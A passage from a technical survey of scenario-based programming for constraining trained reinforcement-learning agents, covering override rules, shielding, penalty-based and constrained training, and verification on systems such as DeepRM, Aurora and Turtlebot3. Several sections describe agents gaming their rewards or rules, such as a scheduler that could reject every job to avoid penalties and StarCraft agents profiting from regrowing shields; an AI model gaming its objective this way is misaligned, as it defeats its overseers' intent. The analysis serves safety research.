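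Both methods also assume that the arbiter chooses every event. Yaacov and colleagues describe the automaton version as a game with a single player. This version can stop a program from making a fatal choice of its own. But if the environment chooses some of the events, a live run may exist only if the environment chooses the right ones.

### Arbiters that learn

Calculating Q\* exactly requires the whole state space. When this is too large, the arbiter can learn from trial runs instead. According to Yaacov and colleagues, Eitan and Harel introduced this idea in *Adaptive Behavioral Programming* (2011). They let individual scenarios give positive or negative reinforcement based on how the current situation relates to a longer-term goal. A 2019 study of a simplified robot-soccer game combined behavioral programming with deep reinforcement learning and a constraint solver.

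The more recent experiments use a reinforcement-learning algorithm that masks forbidden events, so the learner chooses only among events that the b-threads permit. The arbiter itself learns, unlike in methods that penalise a separately trained policy for breaking the rules.

Yaacov and colleagues (2025) tested this on the blueberry pancake maker. The machine adds n portions each of dry and wet mixture. It must meet the conditions for adding blueberries and keep the batter's thickness within a set range. The b-thread that requests the blueberries gives a reward of −0.0001 per step until the machine adds them, and then 1.

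The tests compared learning with a search through the program's states for one valid run, using 200 to 500 portions of each mixture and four thickness limits. Learning took 15 to 20 seconds on average in every setting, while search took from 123 seconds for the smallest program to 927 for one of the largest. Learning time stayed nearly constant because adding portions increases the range of the program's variables but not their number, so the neural network stays the same size. Learning used about 1.8 gigabytes of memory, while search used at most 0.16.

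The speed is impressive, but the task is fairly easy. The machine could also succeed by alternating wet and dry portions, starting with wet, and adding the berries at the first opportunity. Training stopped as soon as the learner found one valid run. The exact methods aim to keep every live run available, which matters if a later rule forbids the run that the learner found.

A similar test used a greatly enlarged version of the must-finish program for the railway crossing, with only its three scheduling b-threads. The largest version had an estimated 11.6 billion states, too many for exhaustive search to be practical, and Yaacov and colleagues report a median learning time of 9 seconds. However, the theorem about live runs assumes exact values of Q\*, so it does not apply to a policy that a neural network has learned approximately. Someone would still have to check that policy before relying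 on it.

Learning also gives weaker evidence than synthesis when there is an opponent. In the bucket game, Yaacov and colleagues trained Cinderella against a stepmother who always followed the same strategy, and the learner soon found good replies. But a strategy that beats one stepmother may lose to another, while a proof of realizability shows that Cinderella has a strategy that beats all of them.

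### Which rule should give way?

When memory is nearly full and a job is waiting, one rule forbids DeepRM, the neural-network scheduler, from starting a job and another forbids it from passing. A tool can find this state and confirm that removing either rule would let the scheduler continue. Removing the memory rule risks crashing the jobs already running, while removing the rule against passing may make the waiting job wait much longer. The b-threads do not record which outcome the owners consider worse, so the tool has no basis for choosing between them.

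The same difficulty can arise when a tool reports no conflict. The four charts about a to e are realizable because the system can avoid performing c, d and e by always performing b before a. This may be right if those events are an emergency procedure that the author hoped never to use. But if users press 2 because they need those events, the synthesised program is useless, even though it satisfies every chart. The charts are identical in both cases, so only their author can say which was intended.

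## What happens when scenarios override a trained agent's actions?

A team that has agreed on its rules still has to connect them to a trained network. The simplest method is to leave the network unchanged and check each action it outputs before it is executed.

### The network as one more b-thread

Katz defines an override rule as a triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩, where P is a condition on the network's input and Q is a condition on its output. If both are true, the system performs action α instead of the action the network selected. For DeepRM, the neural-network scheduler, P could be "slot 3 is empty", Q could be "the network selected starting the job in slot 3", and α could be "pass".

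To write such rules as scenarios, Katz turns observations and possible actions into events. The network becomes a b-thread that waits for an observation and then requests every action the network can output. With the BPpy library, the network and one rule could look like this:

```python
@thread
def network():
    while True:
        yield sync(waitFor=any_observation)
        yield sync(request=all_actions)

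@thread
def no_job_from_an_empty_slot():
    while True:
        seen = yield sync(waitFor=any_observation)
        yield sync(waitFor=any_action,
                   block=starts_in_empty_slots(seen))
```

When the program runs, the engine passes each observation to the neural network, which is outside the `network` b-thread. The neural network scores every action, and the arbiter selects the action with the highest score, or the next-highest if a rule blocks that one.

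The b-thread requests every action, so a model check of this program covers every possible network, and developers can retrain without repeating the check. The check may also report failures that the actual network would never cause.

The b-thread version can behave differently from the triple. DeepRM's original code always changed a bad choice to "pass", whereas Katz's arbiter might start a different job. To force "pass", a rule has to block every other action. If two rules force different actions, no action is left to select, and Katz gives an example of two rules that deadlock together. But a b-thread can keep track of earlier events, unlike a triple, which checks only a single decision. Katz uses this memory for a liveness rule as well as for prohibitions.

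Katz wrote rules for DeepRM and for Custard, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet, but did not measure the rules' effect. *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Scenario-Based Guard Rules* (Katz, 2021) added another case study and extended the method to recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next.

### Tests on a robot and an internet sender

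*Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules* (Ashrov and Katz, 2023) adds measurements. Its first system is Aurora, which also controls a computer's sending rate. The rules make Aurora lower its rate and give way to other traffic. Aurora outputs a number instead of picking from a short list, so the program cannot request every possible output as a separate event. Ashrov and Katz therefore use a proxy event, which stands for the network's output and carries its value. They also add a new b-thread type, the modifier scenario, which can change the proposed event before the engine triggers it. A modifier can replace a rate that is too high with a lower one, while ordinary b-threads can only veto it.

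The second system is Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot that has to find its way through a maze. Ashrov and Katz tested trained agents whose success rates ranged from 4 to 96 percent, running each from 100 starting points with and without override rules. With the rules, the agents collided less often, solved more mazes and needed fewer steps.

This is good evidence that a few rules can improve safety without making an agent worse at its task, since each agent is compared with and without the rules. The weakest agents are an easy test, however, because an agent that fails 96 times in 100 has many failures that a simple rule could prevent.

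### Computing the filter from a model

The Turtlebot3 rules are only as good as the foresight of the people who wrote them. Shielding, which developed separately, also puts a filter between the agent and its environment, but the filter is computed rather than written by hand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shielding to learning agents. The method needs a safety property written in linear temporal logic and a rough model, called an abstraction, of how the environment can respond.

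The running example is a hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve, and its task is to learn which water levels save energy. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, when the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The tank must never run dry or reach 100 litres, and after each switch the valve must keep its new position for at least three seconds.

Someone might write two b-threads for the upper limit. One blocks "open" at 98 litres or more, because another second could bring the level to 100. The other blocks "close" until the valve has been open for three seconds. Each is correct, but together they can leave the agent without an action. The table shows the worst case, in which the inflow is 2 litres per second and there is no outflow.

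| Level when the valve opens | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 95 | 97 | 99, valve may close |
| 94 | 96 | 98, both actions blocked | |
| 95 | 97 | 99, both actions blocked | |
| 96 | 98, both actions blocked | | |
| 97 | 99, both actions blocked | | |

The agent must therefore not open the valve above 93 litres, a number that appears in neither rule. Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm finds it by solving a game against the environment, as synthesis does for charts:

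1. It turns the safety property and the abstraction into automata and combines them. A state of the game records the progress of both.
2. In each round, an observation l that the abstraction allows and the system's reply, an action a, lead from state g to state δ(g, l, a).
3. The algorithm removes every state in which the property has already failed. It then removes every state from which the environment can force the game into a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region W.
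4. After observation l in state g, the shield allows the actions

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the computation takes less than a second. Besides the limit of 93, the algorithm finds that the agent must not close the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away before the valve may open again.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, no run violates the property, and the agent always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation whatever the agent did next. Hand-written rules don't come with any of these guarantees. A model checker can establish the first two for a particular set of b-threads, but it needs a model of the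 environment, which removes much of the convenience of writing the rules by hand.

The proofs hold only if the environment matches the model. If the real valve lets in 3 litres a second, which the model rules out, the game counts this as a win for the system, even if the shield then fails to keep it safe. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main drawback of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment. The method also covers only safety properties, so a shield cannot guarantee that DeepRM eventually runs a waiting job.

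### When every action carries some risk

An ordinary shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad state, however unlikely that is. On a slippery floor, this may rule out almost every move. Researchers therefore built probabilistic shields, which tolerate a small risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard version gives no guarantee about the total risk.

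The standard version compares each action with the safest one available. Suppose it allows any action with up to twice the minimum risk. An agent whose safest action carries a 5 percent risk may choose one that leads to a state where the minimum is 10 percent. In that state, it may choose an action with a 20 percent risk. Both choices are allowed, but the owners may have meant to accept only 10 percent in total.

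Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and allow every policy that does so. In an example like the one in their proof, a robot ends up in room A or room B with equal probability. In each room, one action is harmless and another certainly destroys the robot, and the owners accept a 50 percent risk. A policy that takes the fatal action only in A is acceptable, and so is one that takes it only in B. A shield that allows both policies must permit the fatal action in each room, because it observes only the room the robot has reached. It therefore also allows a policy that takes the fatal action in both rooms, which destroys the robot every time.

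A safe shield therefore has to favour some acceptable policies over others. Heck and colleagues build shields that start out strict and become more permissive as they process more recorded or live behaviour, while always keeping the total risk within the limit. In their experiments, these shields were much more permissive than other safe ones, but they may need a lot of this data.

Other recent work builds shields without being given a model of the environment. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates from samples how likely each outcome is and assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the data. The resulting shield is safe with high confidence, and the agent's return improves as samples accumulate. *ProSh* (2025) uses no explicit model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate, and its theory mainly covers environments without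 randomness. An error in that estimate could let a dangerous action through, as could a missing case in a hand-written rule.

### Which action takes the blocked one's place?

A rule that blocks an action still leaves the choice of replacement open. Katz takes the action with the next-highest score. For Turtlebot3, whose agents choose at random according to learned probabilities, Ashrov and Katz draw again when a rule blocks the result. If B is the set of blocked actions and π(a) the original probability of action a, redrawing selects each permitted action with probability

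π(a) / Σ π(b), summed over all actions b outside B

Suppose an agent gives "forward" a probability of 0.90, "left" 0.09 and "right" 0.01, and a rule blocks "forward". Redrawing until an allowed action comes up gives "left" 90 percent of the time and "right" 10 percent, and takes ten draws on average. Choosing the action with the next-highest probability always gives "left". If the rules block every action, redrawing never ends, so a program that redraws needs a limit on the number of attempts and a fallback that no rule can block, such as stopping the robot.

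Both methods rely on the part of the policy that training has tested least. An agent that nearly always went forward in some situation has rarely tried turning left or right there, so its preference for one over the other may be unreliable.

Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. If every listed action is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one. They tested this on agents learning to cross a grid without hitting walls or a moving opponent. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected it found the shortest route. Agents that named a single action or were penalized for corrections learned worse routes.

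A replacement action can be safe without helping the agent reach its goal. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that existing shields commonly pick a safe action at random or use a fixed backup controller. Their shield instead chooses between safe actions by simulating a few steps ahead. In grid worlds, even a short simulation could be enough to find the best path. The simulation again requires a model, which someone adding a quick override rule to a finished network may not have.

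### Situations the policy never met in training

An override can also put the agent in a situation that its own choices would never have produced. For example, a robot faces a box, with its target directly behind the box. The policy selects "forward", a rule blocks it, and the robot turns left instead. The target is now to its right, so the policy turns right, and the robot faces the box again. It may repeat these turns forever. A collision shield would not prevent this either, because every turn is permitted.

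The policy doesn't learn from the rules how to go round the box, so whether it can depends on its training. The Turtlebot3 results suggest that such loops were not a serious problem, since the agents with rules finished more mazes and took fewer steps. That may not hold for rules that intervene more often, or for tasks where one odd move has lasting effects. For example, a scheduler that has to start its second-choice job may then face a queue unlike any it met in training.

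Using the filter during training reduces this problem, because the agent then experiences what happens after its actions are replaced. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car this way to drive round a block. It never crashed and learned faster than a car trained without the filter, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the filter enforced rules about when to surface and did not change the agent's performance.

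### Why the policy does not learn the rule

Adding an override rule to a trained agent doesn't change the network's weights. If DeepRM proposes an empty slot in a given state, it will propose the same slot every time it is in that state, and the rule will have to block it again.

Even an agent that trains behind a shield may not learn to avoid the forbidden action. Suppose that in state s it proposes an unsafe action a₁, and the shield performs a₂ instead. The environment returns reward r and moves to state s′. If the agent credits this result to a₁, a standard learning method, Q-learning, moves its estimate of a₁'s value towards

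r + γ · maxₐ Q(s′, a)

where γ is the discount rate and Q(s′, a) is the estimated value of action a in the next state. This is also the target for a₂, because the same action was performed in both cases. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer a₂, and as Alshiekh and colleagues point out, unsafe proposals can be part of a policy that is optimal behind the shield.

The alternative is to penalize the agent for proposing a₁ whenever the shield replaces it. The agent can then learn that a₁ is bad without ever carrying it out, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe actions may remain in the final policy. With either method, developers have to keep the shield in place after training.

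An agent that performs well on its task can still need a filter on its actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests an agent crossing slippery ground beside lava. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. With a shield, it earned high rewards early on and fell in only a few times. A developer who copied only the network into another product would lose the shield's protection.

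## Do agents trained against scenarios learn to obey them?

If training had built the rule into the policy, a copied network would keep it. Yerushalmi and colleagues try to build rules in this way by running scenarios alongside the agent during training and changing its reward whenever it takes an action they block. The change is meant only to make the action less rewarding, whereas an override rule would stop or replace it.

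### A penalty for blocked actions

Each action open to the agent corresponds to an event in the scenario program. One training step then works like this:

1. The b-threads run through their own events until the arbiter has none left to select, and then wait for the agent.
2. The agent chooses an action. The environment carries it out and returns a provisional reward R.
3. If a b-thread is blocking the corresponding event, the agent receives αR − Δ instead of R. Here α is a constant between −1 and 1, and Δ is a constant of at least 0.
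4. The b-threads that were waiting for the event move on, even if another b-thread was blocking it.

The last step changes what a block means. In an ordinary behavioral program, a blocked event never happens, so no b-thread has to allow for it. During training, blocked events happen often, so a b-thread that counts events must also wait for the one it blocks, or its count will be wrong. The formula also depends only on whether an event is blocked, so an action that breaks five rules is penalized no more than an action that breaks one.

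A little algebra gives the size of penalty that the agent needs. Let Q(s, a) be the return from the forbidden action a in state s without any penalty, and Q(s, b) the return from the best permitted action b. The formula lowers the reward for a by R − (αR − Δ). If we ignore later penalties, obeying pays when

Δ + (1 − α)R > Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

The right-hand side is what the agent gains by breaking the rule. This gain varies from state to state, so a penalty that is large enough in one state may be too small in another.

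### One rule for an internet sender

The test case was Aurora, the network that sets a computer's sending rate. Aurora's developers had asked whether it could learn to "play well" with the other programs that share a connection. Yerushalmi and colleagues wrote one scenario to discourage it from taking more and more of the bandwidth. The scenario forbids three increases in a row, and in BPpy it could look like this:

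```python
@thread
def no_third_increase():
    increases = 0
    while True:
        forbidden = [INCREASE] if increases >= 2 else []
        last = yield sync(waitFor=any_rate_choice,
                          block=forbidden)
        increases = increases + 1 if last == INCREASE else 0
```

The paper's listing starts blocking one increase later than the text describes. Nobody would notice such a slip by looking at the trained network, which is a good reason to test the scenario by itself first.

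With α set to 0 and the penalty Δ set to 4.5, every blocked action earned a reward of −4.5. Penalties below 2 were too small to make the agent follow the rule, and penalties of 10 or more stopped it from learning its main task.

| | Ordinary training | Training with the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode of 400 steps | 35 to 45 | 1 to 2 |
| Violations as a share of steps | 9 to 11 percent | 0.34 percent |
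| Epochs needed for a good policy | About 3,000 | About 40,000 |

Both agents ended with a similar reward. The drop in violations is too large to be an accident. A sender that chose randomly, with equal odds, between raising and lowering its rate would make a third or later increase in a row at 12.5 percent of steps. Ordinary training left Aurora close to that level, and the penalty brought it far below.

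However, training the agent to obey the rule took about 13 times as long, and the researchers had already called frequent retraining infeasible. The agent also still broke the rule more than once in a typical episode. The researchers counted violations during training, when an agent is still trying out actions, so the finished policy may do better on the same simulated networks. Even if it does, that would be little evidence of how it would behave on networks unlike the simulated ones.

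They also did not measure whether other senders received a fairer share. Aurora chooses the size of each change as well as its direction, so it could raise its rate sharply twice, lower it slightly, and start again without breaking the rule. The penalty teaches the agent to avoid only the one symptom of greed that the scenario describes.

Setting α to 0 could also let the agent raise its reward by breaking the rule. On a badly congested network, the provisional reward might be −10, and a forbidden third increase would change it to −4.5. With α set to 1, each violation would lower the reward by exactly Δ.

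In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Based Modeling* (2023), Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues present the method as a way to impose several constraints at once. They again evaluate it on internet congestion control and call the results promising.

### Penalties from labelled examples

An expert may recognise a bad action without being able to write down the rule it breaks. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, therefore ask the expert only to label examples, each a state and the action a trained agent took in it. They use these labels to train a decision tree, a classifier that works through a series of yes-or-no questions. They then train the agent again, penalising any action the tree classifies as bad.

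Engineers choose which quantities the questions can use, such as the difference between two successive readings or the average of several. A person could inspect and correct a tree about five levels deep. The penalty multiplies a positive reward by a factor between 0 and 1 and divides a negative one by the same factor. With a factor of ½, a reward of 2 becomes 1 and a reward of −2 becomes −4. The penalty therefore never raises the reward for a bad action, but it leaves a reward of 0 unchanged.

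Carmel and Katz tried this on Aurora, on a controller for the traffic lights at a junction, and on the game Snake. Bad behaviour became much less frequent in all three. Performance stayed about the same or improved in two cases and fell slightly in the third.

For Aurora, the bad behaviour was lowering the sending rate when the network was almost perfect. Carmel and Katz found their examples with a numerical test for very low latency and a ratio of sent to received data below 1.2 in all ten recent readings. Anyone who can write that test can also write the rule as a scenario, so this case doesn't show that the method works for rules people can recognise but not state. A tree also judges one state and action at a time, so it can detect a bad sequence only if the state includes enough recent history, as Aurora's does.

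### A budget for each rule

With a fixed penalty, someone has to guess how much reward to deduct for each violation. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (2022) proposes a method that adjusts the penalty during training. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues describe the method in full in *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*.

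They keep the reward as it is and record violations separately. Each scenario k has its own cost, which is 1 at a step where the scenario blocks the agent's action and 0 otherwise. Let J_R(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, Jₖ(π) its expected total cost under scenario k, and dₖ the most that the designer will accept. The task is to find the policy with the highest J_R among those for which

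Jₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every k

Each cost divided by the number of steps is the chance that the agent breaks that rule at a given step. Corsi and colleagues allow a cost of up to dₖ because they consider a cost of exactly zero almost impossible to reach.

The standard way to solve such a problem gives each rule a price λₖ ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier, and combines everything into one expression:

J_R(π) − Σ λₖ(Jₖ(π) − dₖ), summed over all k

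Training adjusts the policy to raise this expression. At the same time, each λₖ rises while violations of its rule exceed their budget and falls while they are below it. In principle, the penalty for a violation keeps rising until the agent does better by staying within the budget.

Corsi and colleagues found this plain version unstable. An untrained agent breaks rules constantly, so the penalties for breaking them can grow very large before it has learned anything useful. The policy then changes mainly to reduce those penalties, and the agent stops exploring. Their robot could only move forward, turn left or turn right, and all three of their rules restricted turning, so it could obey every rule by driving forward until it hit a wall. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* likewise reports that the regular method can become unstable and inefficient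 with several constraints.

The remedy was to limit the prices. Corsi and colleagues give the reward a weight w, so that the policy now changes to raise

w · J_R(π) − Σ λₖJₖ(π)

where w and all the λₖ add up to 1, and the λₖ together make up at most half. For example, if three rules have reached raw prices of 6, 3 and 1, the method scales them down to 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the reward keeps a weight of 0.50. Applied at every step, the scaling formula would fix the price of a single rule at ½ however often the agent broke it. It therefore makes sense only as a cap, for use when the raw prices add up to more than ½.

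The cap stabilises training but weakens enforcement. Since w is at least ½ and no λₖ exceeds ½, the penalty for one violation of a rule can cancel at most one point of reward. If the agent gains more than a point by breaking the rule, training will favour breaking it, no matter how far violations exceed the rule's budget.

### Three rules for a robot

Corsi and colleagues tested the method on Turtlebot3, the small wheeled robot from the override experiments. Here it had to reach a target without a map, using seven distance readings and the target's direction and distance. The reward was 1 for reaching the target, -1 for a collision, and otherwise a small amount for getting closer. Agents trained on this reward alone could be very successful, but they wasted time and energy in three ways, so the researchers wrote a scenario to discourage each one.

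| Rule | What the scenario blocks | Violations per episode without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No turning back and forth | A turn that undoes the one before | About 13 |
| No turn of more than 180° | A seventh turn of 30° in the same direction | About 3 |
| No turning when the way is clear | Any turn while the target is straight ahead with nothing in between | About 17 |

With all three rules in force, these behaviours almost disappeared. With only the rule against turning back and forth, the average success rate settled at about 95 percent, compared with 87 percent for ordinary training. The researchers trained each method from more than 100 random starting points, so this is much firmer evidence than the comparison of two Aurora agents. Some agents trained without any scenario also reached about 95 percent, which suggests that the rule mainly made good results more reliable.

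This rule against turning back and forth might help because it discourages one way of failing at the task. If the robot turns left and then right in still surroundings, it is back where it started, with the same readings. Because its network has no memory, a policy without randomness would repeat the two turns forever and never reach the target. Aurora's rule did not overlap with the reward in this way, and a rule that protects bystanders to the robot's disadvantage may not either.

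Corsi and colleagues also compared their method with fixed penalties. With a penalty of 0.1 per violation, the robot still succeeded at its task but kept making the unwanted turns. A penalty of 1.0 removed most of the turns, but the robot no longer performed well. Their method, which adjusts the penalty, matched the success of the smaller penalty and removed as many unwanted turns as the larger one.

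In theory, a fixed penalty could do the same job. Once the multipliers λₖ settle, a violation of rule k deducts λₖ/w points, exactly as if someone had chosen that penalty at the start. Adjusting the multipliers during training avoids searching for a separate penalty for each rule and lets the penalties change as the agent improves. With three rules and ten candidate penalties for each, a full search would take 10³ = 1,000 training runs.

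### Rarely breaking a rule and never breaking it

Corsi and colleagues then used a neural-network verifier to look for violations the simulator might have missed. A verifier searches for an input that satisfies a given condition and makes the network produce a specified unwanted output. For the rule about a clear path, the condition would describe readings with the target straight ahead and nothing in the way, and the unwanted output would be a turn. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, the network obeys the rule for every input that satisfies the condition. Some verifiers can also check several decisions in a row, which rules about sequences require.

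The researchers took 60 networks trained in the ordinary way and 60 trained with all three rules. Every network had a success rate of at least 85 percent. Each query could run for up to 36 hours.

| Rule | Training | Violation found | Proved compliant | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back and forth | Ordinary | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Back and forth | With scenarios | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| More than 180° | Ordinary | 51 | 0 | 9 |
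| More than 180° | With scenarios | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| Turning when clear | Ordinary | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning when clear | With scenarios | 9 | 34 | 17 |

The verifier could not prove that any ordinary network complied with any of the rules, so 38, 41 and 34 out of 60 is a large improvement. But 22 of the networks trained with scenarios can still turn back and forth, even though they almost never did so in the simulated runs. The table lists results for each rule separately, so the number of networks that passed all three checks could be anywhere from 0 to 34.

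Low violation rates and proofs come apart because they treat inputs differently. If we simplify the robot's readings to a finite list of states, then

violation rate = Σ d(s) · v(s), summed over all states s

where d(s) is the share of steps that the agent spends in state s, and v(s) is 1 if it breaks the rule there and 0 if not. A state that arises once in a million steps adds almost nothing to the rate, but it is enough to defeat a proof, which requires v(s) = 0 in every state. Training has the same blind spot as the rate. The agent pays only for violations in states it visits, so nothing pushes the network towards the right answer anywhere else.

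Some violations that a verifier finds may be harmless because no real room could produce the distance readings that trigger them. Others may involve readings that are rare in the simulator but common in another building. A violation rate applies only to the places where it was measured, while a proof still holds when the robot moves somewhere new. But a proof covers only the network's decisions. If a wheel slips, the robot may turn too far even though the network chose the right action.

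If a rule must never be broken, a developer can keep the scenario in place after training as an override. Training also helps here, because an agent that rarely proposes a forbidden action rarely needs correcting, so the override seldom pushes it into situations it doesn't know how to handle.

### Rules that depend on the past

The robot is penalized for turning left after six left turns, but not for making the same turn after driving forward. Its nine inputs describe only its present surroundings and its target, so they can be identical in the two cases, and the network then has to respond to both in the same way. It can either never turn left when it gets those inputs or occasionally break the rule, but it can't learn the rule as written.

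Reinforcement learning normally assumes the Markov property, meaning that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A scenario that depends on earlier steps breaks this assumption unless the agent's inputs include the relevant part of the past. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work. The problem affects Aurora less because its inputs cover the last ten steps.

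The usual remedy is to let the agent observe how far each rule has progressed. For the 180-degree rule, the agent would receive one more input, with a value from 0 to 6. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues built this idea into reward machines, which they introduced in 2018. A reward machine is a small automaton that changes state as events occur and determines the reward at each step. If the task is to fetch coffee and then take it to an office, the machine has one state for "no coffee yet" and another for "carrying coffee", and the agent earns a reward for reaching the office only in the second state. The agent observes the machine's state together with its surroundings, so the reward no longer depends on anything hidden.

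In 2019, Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues proposed a related device, the restraining bolt, named after a gadget that controls robots in *Star Wars*. Its designer writes requirements as formulas of temporal logic over finite runs and attaches a reward to each. An algorithm converts each formula into an automaton. Even when the bolt has sensors that the agent lacks, the agent needs only the automata's current states in addition to its own inputs. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that learning under these requirements then reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

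With restraining bolts, as with scenarios, a designer can write several requirements separately. A reward machine usually describes a whole task, so adding a requirement means changing the machine or combining it with another. Restraining bolts and reward machines both lack the three declarations of a b-thread. The advantage of scenarios is that the same code can penalize the agent during training and veto its actions afterwards. Developers could combine the approaches, since a b-thread also has a current state that they could pass to the agent.

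### What changes with more rules

The scenario experiments described so far used one to three rules, while a real product might need dozens. Corsi and colleagues expect constrained methods to handle many rules better than fixed penalties do, but they leave systems with many constraints to future work.

Small violation budgets add up when there are many rules. If each of 50 rules may fail at 0.1 percent of steps, up to 5 percent of steps could break some rule, or 20 violations in a 400-step episode. To keep the total at 0.1 percent, the designer would have to give each rule a budget of 0.002 percent. Violations of any one rule would then be so rare that it would be hard to measure during training whether the agent was within budget.

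Corsi and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with rules that an agent seldom has occasion to break, because it receives too little feedback to learn them. Rules against disasters are often of this kind. A robot that comes near a staircase once in 10,000 episodes has almost no opportunity to learn a rule about stairs. Developers can start more episodes near the staircase, but only if they have anticipated the hazard.

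Penalties also change what happens when rules conflict. When the memory rule for the scheduler DeepRM conflicts with its rule against passing, an engine that enforces both leaves DeepRM stuck. Under penalties, DeepRM can always break either rule and accept the penalty. If the rules have separate penalties, it will tend to break the one with the smaller penalty, so the penalty sizes determine which rule takes priority, which the owners may never have discussed.

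Budgets at least make such a conflict measurable. If the two rules clash at 10 percent of steps, the scheduler must break one of them at each of those steps. The two violation rates then add up to at least 10 percent, so no policy can keep both below 1 percent. The penalty weights rise to their cap and stay there, which gives a developer who plots them a reason to look for a conflict. A weight can also stay high because the agent is learning slowly, so this pattern doesn't prove that the rules conflict.

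### Duties that no block expresses

A DeepRM agent trained only against a scenario that forbids starting nonexistent jobs would receive no penalty if it passed at every step. The method of Yerushalmi and colleagues penalizes only blocked actions, so a b-thread that requests "start the waiting job" does not affect the reward, however long the agent ignores the request. The constrained method has the same limit because its costs also count only blocked actions.

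A deadline solves part of the problem. If a b-thread blocks "pass" once a job has waited too long, the agent incurs a penalty for each further delay. But the agent learns about the duty only by missing the deadline. Before then, the scenario doesn't reward progress toward fulfilling the duty. If the duty takes several actions to complete, the penalty also doesn't indicate which action should come first.

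Yerushalmi and colleagues plan to add rewards for desirable actions. Yaacov and colleagues already let a b-thread attach a reward to any synchronisation point. In their pancake maker, a reward expresses "add the blueberries eventually" without prescribing when. This would be hard to do with blocks because the right moment depends on the thickness of the batter.

Paying for duties has its own dangers. If DeepRM earned a point each time it started a waiting job, and could also cancel jobs and put them back in the queue, it might start and cancel the same job over and over. This is the mistake that let the StarCraft agents profit from regrowing shields. The reward that Yaacov and colleagues defined for the must-finish mark avoids it by charging one point when a duty arises and returning the point when the agent fulfils it. With a discount rate γ, a duty that takes n steps is worth

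−1 + γⁿ

which is never positive. If γ is 0.9, fulfilling the duty after two steps costs 0.19 points and fulfilling it after 20 steps costs 0.88. The agent can't profit by repeating the cycle, and delay costs it more.

But an agent can then minimize its penalties by avoiding duties altogether. A scheduler that was able to reject jobs could avoid the initial penalty by rejecting every job, and it would have a perfect record on waiting jobs. Someone has to anticipate this and write another scenario that forbids rejecting jobs without good reason, which in turn requires an event that represents a good reason.

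## Can people who do not program write and maintain scenarios?

If a scheduler starts rejecting jobs to avoid recorded failures, the first person to notice will probably be someone who needs those jobs done, and that person may never have programmed. Advocates of scenarios have long wanted such people to write rules themselves. In *Steps towards Scenario-Based Programming with a Natural Language Interface*, Gordon and Harel hope that programming in English will increase the number of people who could program.

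Writing and maintaining an agent's scenarios takes four separate abilities. A nurse on a ward where a robot delivers medicine has to write scenarios, such as one that keeps the robot out of a room during an examination. The nurse also has to read the scenarios colleagues wrote, predict what the robot will do when all of them apply at once, and change the set when the ward's routine changes. There is a fair amount of research on writing scenarios, a little on reading them and predicting their combined effect, and hardly any on changing them.

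Most of their participants were also already learning to program. Several papers by Giora Alexandron, Michal Armoni, Michal Gordon and David Harel draw on the same two classes of computer science students, one of nine graduate students and one of 19 final-year high-school students. Harel taught the graduate students and Gordon did most of the teaching at the high school, so the researchers were assessing their own language and courses.

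### Demonstrations, sentences and blocks

Play-in lets a user write a chart by acting it out on a mock-up of the system. Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Previous Programming Experience on the Learning of Scenario-Based Programming*, give the example of a car whose cruise control must switch off when the driver brakes. The user clicks the brake on a picture of the controls, and the tool adds this event to the chart's trigger. The user then acts out the response, in which the cruise unit releases the brake and the accelerator and turns itself off, and the tool adds each step to the chart.

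A demonstration shows an event happening, but not whether it may or must happen. Gordon and Harel point out in *Evaluating a Natural Language Interface for Behavioral Programming* that users have to set this from a menu, along with any conditions. Users also have to mark where the trigger ends and the response begins. This makes demonstration awkward for restraining an agent, because most such rules are prohibitions. A user can act out the forbidden sequence, but still has to use a menu to add the condition that makes it forbidden.

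Someone also has to build the mock-up, which is easy enough for a phone because it already has buttons and a display to copy. DeepRM, the neural-network scheduler, has neither, so a designer would first have to decide how to draw a waiting job or a nearly full memory. Harel and Marelly also warned that their Play-Engine was a research tool, less reliable and harder to use than professional software.

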